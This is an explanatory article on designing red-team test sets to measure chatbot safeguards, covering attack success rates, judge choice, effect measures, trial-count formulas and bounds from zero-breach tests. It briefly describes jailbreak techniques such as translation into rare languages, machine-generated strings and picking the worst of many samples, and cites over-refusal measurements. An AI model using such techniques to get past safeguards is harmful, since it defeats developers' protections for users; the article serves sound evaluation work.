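# Designing red-team test sets to measure safeguard effectiveness efficiently

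## What a safeguard test measures

Red teaming an AI system means attacking it on purpose to find out whether it will misbehave. With chatbots, the attack is usually a prompt containing a harmful request, sometimes surrounded by other text meant to get it past the system's defences, which developers call safeguards. Some safeguards are built into the model, such as refusal training, which teaches it to decline certain requests. Others are added around it, such as a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer puts before every conversation) or a classifier (a separate program that blocks incoming messages or outgoing answers it flags as harmful).

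Red teams traditionally looked for individual weaknesses. Increasingly, they also measure how often a chatbot gives harmful answers and how much a safeguard reduces that rate. Each attempt costs money because it uses computing time and a person or program has to read the answer, so a developer who picks prompts badly can spend a large budget and still not know whether the safeguard helped.

Suppose a company's chatbot already has refusal training, and the company wants to know what it would gain by adding a classifier. Its testers collect 200 adversarial prompts and run each one once without the classifier and once with it. Each run of a prompt against one version of the system is a trial, so the test has 400 trials. A judge then marks each response as harmful or not. The judge may be a person, another language model, or a simple rule, such as marking a response as harmful if it contains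 none of the usual refusal phrases. A trial whose response the judge marks as harmful is a breach, and the share of trials that are breaches is the attack success rate. If the judge finds 80 breaches in the 200 trials without the classifier and 20 in the 200 trials with it, the attack success rates are 40% and 10%.

Test results partly reflect luck. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, without any jailbreak wrapping. When they tested the requests in their main benchmark, a language-model judge found no breaches. When they collected 100 responses to each request and scored the worst-looking one, the same judge counted breaches on half of the requests, though some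 of the responses were incoherent or off the subject.

For a given system, safeguard, judge and settings, each prompt i has a fixed breach probability p_i, the chance that a single trial ends in a breach. The baseline rate is the average of the 200 breach probabilities without the classifier, and the observed 40% is an estimate of it.

### Difficulty and spread

A prompt is difficult if it is hard for the system to handle safely, so a more difficult prompt has a higher breach probability. Researchers use the word in both this sense and the opposite one. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) use it in this sense, giving high difficulty to prompts on which even fairly safe models respond unsafely. Both use statistics from educational testing and treat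 each prompt as an exam question that the model can fail. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a difficult behaviour is one that is hard to elicit from the model, which makes it an easy test for the system.

Two test sets can have the same average difficulty but very different breach probabilities for individual prompts. In one set of 200 prompts, every prompt might have a breach probability of 0.4. In another, 80 prompts might breach every time and 120 never. A single run through either set gives about 80 breaches. A set's spread is the variance of its breach probabilities. It is zero for the first set and 0.24 for the second, which is the highest possible variance for an average of 0.4.

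Real sets fall in between, and the spread of breach probabilities across their prompts can change while the average stays the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ran 100 harmful prompts repeatedly on two versions of Llama 2, varying how randomly the model picked its words. The average success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the breach probabilities of many prompts fell while others rose from practically zero to a small value.

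### A rate is an estimate of something

An attack success rate is incomplete on its own, first because it can be a share of trials or a share of prompts. In the company's test the two are the same, because each prompt gets one trial per version. If the testers allow ten trials, a prompt with a breach probability of 0.5 has a 99.9% chance of breaching at least once and about a 0.1% chance of breaching all ten times. A rule that counts a prompt after any single breach and a rule that requires ten out of ten would therefore almost always classify this prompt differently. For this reason, *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of four automated attacks, makes the number of repeat evaluations an explicit part of the rate. Raising that number from one to ten can sharply cut the reported rate even though the attack is unchanged.

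The choice of judge matters as much. Nguyen and colleagues compared eight kinds of attack on three open models. Attacks that translated the request into a rarely used language had the highest success rate of the eight under a keyword rule (96.0%) and the lowest under a language-model judge that checked whether the response gave a specific and convincing answer (2.7%). The researchers read one model's final responses and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. The keyword rule counted such responses as successes because it looked only for refusal phrases, and they contained none.

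The result also depends on the choice of attacks. One of the safeguards Alotaibi and Ahmed tested was a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. It blocked all 100 prompts that contained one machine-generated string of characters and none of 100 prompts written in fluent sentences. It would block half of a set with equal numbers of each, and a tester could get any block rate from 0% to 100% by changing the mixture.

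Chouldechova and colleagues combine these observations in one framework. They argue that an observed rate is an estimate of a quantity in some wider population, and that comparing two rates means comparing the two underlying quantities. To define the quantity, a tester has to specify four things: what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker has and how frequent each one is, the conditions and resources under which the attacker works, and the rule for turning several attempts into one verdict. The target population is the set of attacks the testers want to draw a conclusion about, along with their frequencies. For the company, that might be the attacks its users will send next year, which its 200 prompts stand in for.

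The framework is based on a comparison with medicine. In a hypothetical clinical trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. This difference describes the patients in the trial. Calling the new treatment superior extends the result to patients outside the trial and assumes that three-year survival is the right measure, regardless of side effects or price.

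The comparison of rates supports such a claim only if two conditions hold. The first, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, is that it must make sense to compare the two underlying quantities. Comparing two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one fails this condition, and adding more patients would not fix it. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate must accurately measure its own quantity.

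Red teamers sometimes compare attack success rates measured over different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize one such comparison, in which Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack method and 31% for a rival. The 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the rival method got one response per request. A request with a 1% chance of a breach per attempt has a 98% chance of at least one breach in 392 attempts, so the two figures don't show which method is stronger.

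To assess validity, the same researchers examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another published evaluation. Some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts in the political activities category, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's usage policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be fine. A chatbot that answers such questions will have a high attack success rate but may still be safe.

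The company's test does well on coherence, since only the classifier changes between the two runs. Its validity is less certain. The prompts have to be harmful by the company's own definition and resemble what attackers will send. The judge also has to make mistakes at the same rate in both runs, which is not guaranteed because a blocked response is a fixed notice that any judge can score, while the unblocked chatbot produces long, ambiguous text.

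### Three ways to state the effect

The safeguard effect is the change in the breach rate that the safeguard causes. The standard measures for yes-or-no outcomes come from medical statistics, and Higgins, Li and Deeks (2023), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, divide them into differences and ratios. The difference between breach rates of 40% and 10% is 30 percentage points. The ratio is 10% divided by 40%, or 0.25, so a quarter of the breaches remain. The odds ratio divides the odds instead, which are the number of breaches per non-breach. The odds are 80 to 120 (0.67) without the classifier and 20 to 180 (0.11) with it, so the odds ratio is one sixth, or about 0.17.

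So the classifier removes 30 points, or three quarters of the breaches, or five sixths of the odds, all from the same 400 trials. The measures drift further apart when the rates change:

| Breach rate without and with the safeguard | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 10% (the company's classifier) | 30 points | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 90% and 60% | 30 points | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 4% and 1% | 3 points | 0.25 | 0.24 |
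| 74% and 3% (a guard model that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested) | 71 points | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The first two rows have the same difference and the same odds ratio, yet one classifier stops three in four breaches and the other stops one in three. The first and third rows have the same ratio, but one difference is ten times the other. *What's the Risk*, a guide for medical readers, contains the same warning, with the example that a ratio of 2 describes both 0.2% against 0.1% and 90% against 45%.

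Odds ratios are also easy to misread. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* includes a trial in which 73.8% of people with a subsidy took a malaria test, compared with 51% of people without one. Those with the subsidy were 1.45 times as likely to take the test, but the odds ratio is 2.7, so reading it as "2.7 times as likely" badly overstates the effect. When breaches are rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities, as the third row shows.

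The best measure depends on the use. The difference most closely reflects the number of harmful answers avoided per hundred attacks, but it shrinks on a test set of easy prompts, where there are few breaches to remove. Statisticians often model the odds ratio because a constant odds ratio never pushes a rate below zero or above one. Publishing both raw rates is more useful than publishing any one measure, because readers can calculate all three measures from the rates but cannot recover the rates from a single measure.

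A reported baseline needs checking because it may include the safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) found that the rate of unsafe responses from eight open models rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, calls this 7.57-point difference the resilience gap. The baseline is the same harmful requests without the attacker's wrapping, and the safeguards are in place both times. The gap therefore measures the effect of the attack. Measuring the effect of the safeguards would take a run with them off.

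### What the number is for

A drop in attack success from 40% to 10% is only part of the evidence needed to decide whether to release the chatbot. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, describes a five-step process. The developer first states what the safeguards must prevent, and ideally which attackers it has in mind. It then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans regular reassessment, and finally decides whether the evidence and the plan together meet the requirement. The test's target population should come from the first step, and its attack success rates are part of the evidence gathered in the third.

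That doesn't settle how low a rate is low enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* frames the problem as choosing a metric and setting a threshold on it for each level of risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which institute researchers wrote with outside colleagues, works through one answer for an imaginary developer. It sets out a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. In the example, experts draw up a representative set of harmful requests, and red teamers try to get the protected assistant to fulfil them. The developer then plots the number of requests each red teamer has got the assistant to fulfil against the time that person has spent.

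These curves feed a model of real-world misuse, which calculates the expected harm that the assistant adds. The other inputs are estimates of how many people attempt a given harm each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a success does. The developer releases the assistant only if the risk is below a threshold and keeps testing afterwards. If the estimated risk approaches the threshold, the developer repairs the safeguards or restricts access within a month. In one illustrative simulation, an attack that defeats every safeguard takes three months to push the risk over the threshold, so a month to respond seems tolerable. The researchers call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

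This safety case measures attacker effort in hours, and a breach rate on 200 fixed prompts cannot simply replace that measurement. Both kinds of test assume that the requests represent what real users would ask. The safety case must support this claim, among others, because if it is false, the risk estimate is not valid, no matter how many trials the red team has run.

### The cost that these tests leave out

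If the company's classifier blocked every message, it would score zero breaches out of 200. As Maple and colleagues put it, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". An adversarial test set contains only requests that the system should refuse, so it cannot measure how often a safeguard blocks harmless requests by mistake. That requires a separate set of harmless prompts.

Across 134 language models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that those better at refusing harmful requests on two benchmarks tended to be worse at answering innocent requests that look harmful, with correlations between -0.67 and -0.77. GovAI's technical report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers publish false-positive rates on benign prompts alongside the safeguards' performance.

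False-refusal rates, like breach rates, are meaningful only for a specified population of prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a false-refusal rate of 83% for a stack of seven safeguards, on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a classifier system that ran in the background on a month of real traffic to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. Most of that traffic presumably looked nothing like an attack, so the two rates can't be compared directly. The second system may well refuse fewer harmless prompts than the first would on the same test, but these figures don't show how many fewer.

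## How the average difficulty of prompts sets the number of trials

The company in the running example ran 400 trials, 200 with its classifier and 200 without, and saw the breach rate fall from 40% to 10%. It could have detected a drop that large with about 30 trials per version. If the classifier had only brought the rate down to 35%, the company would have needed nearly 1,500 trials per version, and 200 would probably have been too few to detect the drop. The number of trials needed depends on the breach rates with and without the safeguard. Testers can't choose how good the safeguard is, but they can change the baseline rate, the one without the safeguard, by choosing easier or harder prompts.

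### From two rates to a number of trials

Each version of the system, with or without the safeguard, is one arm of the test. Suppose the testers run n trials in each arm, each with a fresh prompt picked at random from a large pool. Let a be the true breach rate without the safeguard and b the rate with it. Each trial either ends in a breach or doesn't, so the variance of its outcome is a(1 − a) without the safeguard and b(1 − b) with it. The variance is highest, at 0.25, when the breach rate is 50%. It falls to 0.09 at 10% or 90% and approaches zero as the rate nears 0% or 100%.

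Averaging n trials divides the variance by n, and the variances of two independent arms add. The standard error of the measured difference is therefore the square root of [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / n, which is roughly how far the measured difference typically is from the true one. With the company's 200 trials per arm, the standard error is 4.1 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval around the measured 30-point drop runs from about 22 to 38 points.

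The spread of difficulty does not appear in this expression. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from which prompts the testers sampled and a part that comes from the randomness of the model's answers. With one trial per fresh prompt, the two parts always add up to a(1 − a). A pool where every prompt has a breach probability of 0.4 therefore needs the same number of trials as one where 40% of prompts always breach and the rest never do, even though all the variance comes from the model's randomness in the first pool and from the sampling of prompts in the second. Spread starts to matter once testers repeat prompts or use the same ones in both arms, which usually saves trials.

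A test can raise a false alarm, by finding an effect where there is none, or it can miss a real effect. By convention testers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm (the significance level) and a 20% chance of a miss. The chance of detecting an effect of a given size is the test's power, so a 20% chance of a miss means 80% power. To hold false alarms to 5%, the testers count a difference as real only if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true difference has to sit another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in all. Setting a − b equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

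trials per arm = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. The term in square brackets is the noise of a single trial in each arm. The term below the line is the squared gap between the two rates, so a gap half as wide takes roughly four times as many trials. Miller gives a more general formula, which reduces to this one when each prompt gets a single trial and the arms share no prompts.

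The multiplier of 7.85 applies to one comparison at the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power. For 90% power it rises to 10.5. It also rises when a test makes many comparisons, because each one adds a chance of a false alarm and the significance level is lowered to compensate. *SkillShield* (2026), which tested written security instructions for coding agents, compared each version of them with five baselines and therefore lowered the level to 1%, which raises the multiplier to 11.7. *Mind the GAP* (2026) made 18 planned comparisons across six models and lowered the level to about 0.28%, which raises it to 14.7. The study calculated that its 252 or so runs per condition could detect gaps of 10 to 13 points, which agrees with the formula at the 5% level. At the stricter level, the smallest gap it could reliably detect near a 50% rate is about 17 points.

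The formula is approximate and tends to underestimate the number of runs needed. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents with long-term memory, did the same calculation with Fisher's exact test, a more conservative method that stays valid for small counts. It found that telling 0% from 10% takes about 80 runs per arm (the formula gives 71), 5% from 15% takes 160 (137), 10% from 20% takes 250 (196), and 50% from 60% takes 450 (385). A tester who plans to use the exact test should therefore add up to about a quarter to the formula's result.

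### What it costs to see a rate halved

When a safeguard halves the breach rate, detecting the effect takes more trials if the baseline rate is lower. Detecting a drop from 50% to 25% takes about 55 trials per arm, and a drop from 10% to 5% takes about 430. A drop from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670, a figure Kaur (2026) also reports in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

Detecting a halving of the baseline rate takes about 11 times as many trials at a 1% baseline as at a 10% baseline. The number of trials needed is proportional to the noise term divided by the square of the gap. Between the 10% and 1% baselines, the noise term falls by a factor of about nine, but the gap narrows from five points to half a point, so its square falls by a factor of 100.

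In the exact-test figures above, by contrast, the gap stays fixed at ten points. Comparing 0% with 10% takes the fewest trials, and comparing 50% with 60% takes the most because the noise is greatest there. Difficult prompts therefore save trials only if they widen the gap, which depends on how the safeguard acts.

### Which prompts are best depends on the safeguard

An output classifier that catches half of all harmful responses, whatever prompt produced them, halves every breach probability. Substituting b = a/2 into the formula reduces it to 7.85 × (6/a − 5), which falls steadily as a rises, so harder prompts always reduce the number of trials needed. At a baseline of 90%, the safeguard brings the rate down to 45% and the formula gives 13 trials per arm. The approximation is crude with so few trials, so a careful tester would run about 20, which is still a very small test.

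Other safeguards may work more like an extra push towards refusal, which stops many prompts that were only just getting through but does little against those that easily succeed. A simple model of this is that the safeguard cuts the odds of a breach to a third for every prompt. A 50% breach rate then falls to 25%, as before, but a 90% rate falls only to 75%, because odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1.

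| Baseline rate | Rate after halving | Trials per arm | Rate after cutting the odds to a third | Trials per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,670 | 0.34% | 2,355 |
| 10% | 5% | 432 | 3.6% | 236 |
| 50% | 25% | 55 | 25% | 55 |
| 90% | 45% | 13 | 75% | 97 |
| 99% | 49.5% | 8 | 97.1% | 801 |

For the safeguard that cuts the odds of a breach, the test needs the fewest trials, 51 per arm, when the baseline breach rate is about 63%, which the safeguard lowers to 37%. Any baseline between 40% and 80% keeps the number under 65. Very hard prompts are as inefficient as very easy ones. A test using prompts that breach 99% of the time would need about 15 times as many trials as one using prompts that breach 50% of the time.

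Under item response theory, which is used to analyze exam questions, prompts of medium difficulty are also the most informative. In the model that Spagliardi and colleagues fitted to safety benchmarks, the information a prompt gives about a system is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a safe answer. P(1 − P) is 0.25 for a prompt that the system handles safely half the time and about 0.01 for one that it handles safely 99% of the time.

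A safeguard can also block some kinds of attack completely and ignore the rest, as the filter that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested did. Suppose every prompt in the pool has a breach probability of 40%, and the safeguard blocks only one kind of attack. If that kind makes up half the pool, the breach rate falls from 40% to 20% and the test needs about 78 trials per arm. If it makes up a tenth, the rate falls only to 36% and the test needs about 2,300. Even if every prompt's breach probability were doubled to 80%, the test would still need about 440 trials per arm in the second case. If the pool contains no attacks of that kind, the test can't detect the effect, however many trials it runs or however hard the prompts are.

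Here, covering each kind of attack matters more than average difficulty. Testing each kind separately also takes far fewer trials. For the kind that the safeguard blocks, the attack success rate falls from 40% to zero, and fewer than 20 trials per arm are enough to detect that drop. The testers then know which attacks the safeguard stops, which they could not tell from an average over the whole pool.

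Some real defences come close to this all-or-nothing pattern. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, which used 40 runs per condition, the effect of a defence on any one model was either at most 2.5 percentage points or at least 97.5. The study therefore needed few runs, but it warns that its design could easily miss a partial effect. Its power to tell 0% from 10% was only 0.21.

Differences between models can also depend on the kind of attack. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran four families of automated attack against two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The most successful family breached Opus 4.8 in 8.52% of attempts and Fable 5 in 5.02%. A weaker family breached them in 3.00% and 0.42%. Each of these two families made 7,826 attempts per model. By the formula, telling the models apart takes about 805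 trials per model with the strong attacks and about 390 with the weak ones. The weak attacks make the better test because Fable 5's relative advantage is much larger against them. The two models differ in more than one safeguard, but the same formula applies.

Testers seldom know in advance how a new safeguard will behave. A baseline in the middle of the range is a sensible default, since it requires 55 trials in both columns of the table. Very easy prompts require many trials under both assumptions, while very hard ones require few under one and many under the other. A small pilot with easy, medium and hard prompts of several kinds would show which assumption is closer. Selecting prompts to hit a chosen difficulty is risky because they may no longer resemble the attacks the test is meant to represent.

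### Floor and ceiling effects

Some prompts never breach, with or without the safeguard, and others always breach in both arms. Statisticians call this a floor or ceiling effect: results are too close to the bottom or top of the scale for a difference to show. Such prompts use up trials without providing any information about the safeguard.

Suppose the safeguard cuts the breach probability of some prompts from 50% to 25%. A test made only of these prompts needs 55 trials per arm. If they make up only half the pool and the other prompts never breach, the overall rates become 25% and 12.5%, and the test needs about 150 trials per arm. If the other prompts always breach instead, the overall rates become 75% and 62.5%, and the test needs about 210 per arm.

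Leaving out prompts at the floor or ceiling changes what the result means. Removing the prompts at the floor doubles the drop from 12.5 points to 25, but the ratio of the two rates stays at 0.5. Removing the prompts at the ceiling also doubles the drop, but it changes the ratio from 0.83 to 0.5, so a safeguard that leaves most breaches in place appears to stop half of them. Prompts that no safeguard can stop may be the ones the developer should worry about. Testers who remove them to save trials should report how many they removed and the effect on the original mix.

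In *SkillShield*, the baseline refusal rates were so low that a paired test could not give an informative comparison, and the study reported the rates without a significance test. At the other extreme, Kaur considers an attack procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against safe and unsafe systems alike. A failed attack is therefore no evidence of which kind of system it faced, so the procedure can't distinguish them, even though its high success rate makes it look like a tough test.

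Whether a prompt is at the floor or ceiling depends on the system, the judge and the number of attempts. Half of the requests that Nguyen and colleagues sent to Llama 2 were no longer at the floor once the researchers scored the worst of 100 responses to each. Franco had five AI judges rate each suspected breach. Over 15,652 attempts on Opus 4.8, the breach rate was 10.39% if one vote was enough, 5.76% if four judges had to agree, and 1.37% if all five did. To detect a safeguard that halves the rate, a tester would need about 410, 780 or 3,400 trials per arm, respectively. Strict judging may well be right, but it moves the same prompts towards the floor.

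### Are the usual test sets large enough?

Common jailbreak datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often use fewer. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) list published evaluations that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts. They calculate that 75 breaches in 150 trials give a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for the true breach rate.

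They also rework a published comparison of two older models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using counts estimated from a chart. On 313 harmful prompts, an automated judge found that o1 breached in about 12% of cases and Claude in about 21%, a statistically significant difference. By the formula, detecting a gap of that size takes about 290 prompts, so the dataset was just large enough. When people judged the responses, the rates were 8% and 10%, and the difference was no longer significant. Detecting a true gap that small would take about 3,200 prompts per model.

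Researchers usually keep test sets small because attacks take a lot of compute. Beyer and colleagues note that one widely used automated attack needs 256,000 passes through the model to prepare a single prompt. They also say that a small set can be enough when the effect is large, which is consistent with the formula. For example, a handful of trials would be enough to detect a safeguard that takes the rate from 90% to 10%. But a set of that size is too small for ranking methods that perform about equally well, and researchers sometimes use it for that.

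Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, to justify the set of 200 harmful questions in *GuidedBench*. With 1,000 resamples at each sample size from 10 to 200, the average width of the 95% confidence interval shrank quickly up to about 100 questions and reached 6.21 points at 200. They conclude that 200 questions give over 90% power to tell jailbreak methods apart, because the gaps between methods "typically exceed 10%".

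The calculation holds for gaps of that size. An interval 6.21 points wide implies a standard error of about 1.6 points per method, so two methods 10 points apart are easy to separate. By the same arithmetic, the smallest gap that 200 questions can detect with 80% power is about 6 points. But the benchmark's own results don't support the premise. Of the 45 pairs among the ten methods it tested, only 22 differ by more than 10 points in average score, and no two neighbours in the ranking differ by more than 6.5 points. Four of the methods ran on only two of the five target models, so the averages are not strictly comparable. The set can therefore separate strong methods from weak ones, but it can't reliably rank methods with similar scores.

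The result doesn't carry over to ordinary breach counts either, because GuidedBench gives each response partial credit for the harmful elements it contains, and its scores vary less than yes-or-no outcomes do. With 200 yes-or-no trials per arm and a 50% baseline breach rate, a test has 80% power to detect a drop of about 14 points. With a 10% baseline, the rate has to fall to about 3% for the test to have the same power. If the baseline is below 3.8%, the test has less than 80% power even when the safeguard stops every breach.

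How much prompt difficulty matters depends on the system being tested. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) compares four language models on 224 Korean adversarial prompts, most of them conversations of several turns. In the mode without extended reasoning, the attack success rates were 12.1% for A.X K2, 21.9% for Qwen3.5, 59.4% for A.X K2's predecessor, A.X K1, and 66.1% for GLM-5.1. About a dozen prompts would have been enough to distinguish A.X K2 from A.X K1. Distinguishing A.X K2 from Qwen3.5 would require about 225, almost exactly the number in the test. Distinguishing A.X K1 from GLM-5.1 would require over 800, so the order of the two weakest models is uncertain. Since all four models faced the same prompts, the numbers actually needed are probably somewhat lower.

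Kaur calculated the power of eight public test suites, each with 250 to 2,100 items, to detect a halving of the harm rate. At a baseline harm rate of 1%, none reached 80% power. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, had 22.6%, and HarmBench, with 400, had 18.7%. These figures use a one-sided test, which is more lenient than the formula above. At a baseline of 8%, half of the suites reached 80%. The baselines are assumptions, and two of the suites don't measure harmful answers, so the results show what sets of this size can detect and don't rank the suites by quality.

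Franco's figures show roughly where recent models fall on this scale. Across the two attack families that all the tested models faced, 902 of 15,652 attempts breached Opus 4.8 (5.76%) and 426 breached Fable 5 (2.72%). On the later Fable 5.1, 1,282 attempts succeeded (8.19%), although those attacks came from a different attacker model. These rates already include the effect of the models' own safeguards, so a developer adding another safeguard would start from them.

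To detect a new safeguard that halves the breach rate, the developer would need about 780 trials per arm on Opus 4.8 and about 1,700 on Fable 5. With only the weakest of the four attack families, which breached Opus 4.8 in 80 of 46,956 attempts and Fable 5 in 17, the developer would need about 28,000 and 130,000. A 200-prompt test on Fable 5 would detect even a perfect safeguard less than half the time. It would yield five or six breaches without the new safeguard, and Fisher's exact test requires at least six for a significant difference even if the protected arm has none.

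## Rare breaches, clean results and scoring errors

A test of a strong safeguard may find no breaches. Suppose the company improves its classifier, runs its 200 prompts through the protected chatbot again and gets 200 safe responses. The measured breach rate is 0%, but the true rate may be higher. A chatbot that breaches once in 200 attempts on average has a 37% chance of producing no breaches in the same test.

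### What zero breaches prove

If the true breach rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all end safely is (1 − p)^n. That chance shrinks as p grows. The value of p at which it falls to 5% is the upper 95% confidence bound on the breach rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 200 clean trials the bound is 1.49%. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one such test in 20 would come out clean. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound for n clean trials is roughly 3/n, or 1.5% for 200 trials. This shortcut is known as the rule of three. It is too pessimistic for very small tests. For ten clean trials it gives 30%, while the exact formula gives 25.9%.

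The same formula works for other confidence levels. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of how to certify automated control systems, calculates that about 45 clean runs are enough to show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5%. Showing this with 95% confidence requires 59. A single breach among the company's 200 trials would raise the upper bound from 1.5% to 2.4%.

Medicine has used such bounds for decades. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites doctors who advocate publishing them for surgical and drug complications that have not yet occurred, because zero observed cases do not mean zero risk. The bound is only an upper limit on the rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when harm is rare, the exact interval often has a lower limit of zero. Two chatbots with no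 breaches in 200 prompts could therefore have breach rates of 1% and 0.001%, and the test would not show which is safer.

### How far a clean result should move belief

An upper bound does not say how much more confident a developer should be after the test than before it. Kaur answers that question by comparing two hypotheses about the system. Under one, its harm rate is unacceptably high, say 1%. Under the other, it is half as high, 0.5%. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the observed result under the first hypothesis divided by its chance under the second. For n clean trials it is

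[(1 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.005)]^n

Multiplying the odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after the test. For the company's 200 clean trials the ratio is 0.37, so someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now favour the safer one by 2.7 to 1.

The number of clean prompts required for a given shift follows from the same expression. Kaur sets it beside a different standard, which she calls false certification: the chance that a system with the unacceptable rate passes the test without a single breach. Her figures for both are:

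| Standard | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift twofold towards safety | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The 299 in the second row comes from applying the rule of three in reverse, since it takes 299 clean prompts to bring the upper bound down to 1%. Each of the other rows needs about twice as many prompts as it would if the test only had to distinguish the harm rate from zero, because the test must distinguish it from half that rate.

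The right row depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than delaying a safe one. That regulator should require evidence that shifts the odds a hundredfold.

Every test budget therefore has what Kaur calls an evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which one result can move the odds. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result can shift the odds twofold only if the harm rate in question is above about 1.4 in 100,000. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, it shifts them by a factor of only 1.65. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. She does not claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is this rare, because nobody has reliable rates for such harms.

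A judge that also counts borderline answers as breaches raises the measured harm rate and may bring a category of harm back above the threshold. This helps only if the extra answers come mainly from unsafe systems.

Kaur applied these standards to the eight public test suites described in the previous section. Seven had the 299 prompts needed at a harm rate of 1%, but none had the 2,995 needed at 0.1%. A system with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts 59% of the time, and all 2,100 items in the largest suite 12% of the time. She concludes that existing benchmarks are informative about common harms but far too small for rare ones.

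### A clean sheet against a single breach

People tend to assume that one breach tells them more than any number of safe responses. Kaur shows that this depends on the harm rate. One breach in n trials has a likelihood ratio of 2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^(n − 1), where p is the unacceptable rate and the safer rate is again half of it. The factor of 2 is there because a breach is twice as likely from the system with twice the rate, and the rest of the expression accounts for the other n − 1 trials, which were clean. For 520 prompts, her figures translate into these changes in the odds:

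| Unacceptable rate | After no breaches | After one breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 times towards safe | 6.8 times towards safe |
| 0.5% | 3.7 times towards safe | 1.8 times towards safe |
| 0.1% | 1.3 times towards safe | 1.5 times towards unsafe |
| 0.01% | 1.03 times towards safe | 1.95 times towards unsafe |

In the top row, even one breach in 520 trials is evidence for a 0.5% breach rate over a 1% rate, because a system would produce about five breaches at 1% and between two and three at 0.5%.

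A single breach and a clean result carry equal weight as evidence when the breach rate is about 0.69/n, where n is the number of prompts. That is 0.13% for 520 prompts and 0.35% for the company's 200. Below that rate, a single breach is stronger evidence than a clean result. As the rate falls further, a clean result provides almost no evidence, while the weight of a single breach approaches a factor of two.

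The points above concern how often a system breaches, not whether it can produce a given harmful answer at all. A breach that testers can reproduce shows that the system can produce the answer. Clean trials are only weak evidence that it can't, because a system that produces the answer very rarely will usually pass them too.

### Attacks that tell safe systems from unsafe ones

The calculation so far assumes a fixed list of prompts. Kaur extends it to any testing procedure, including a skilled person who adapts to the system's replies. This version replaces the harm rates with the procedure's success rates at eliciting harm from an unsafe system and from an acceptably safe one.

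If a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, which multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. A fixed benchmark whose prompts breach an unsafe system 0.1% of the time and a safer one 0.05% of the time needs about 4,400 prompts without a breach to shift the odds as much. The campaign is more efficient because of the large gap between its two success rates. If it succeeded against 85% of safe systems instead of 10%, five failed campaigns in a row would shift the odds less than one does at 10%.

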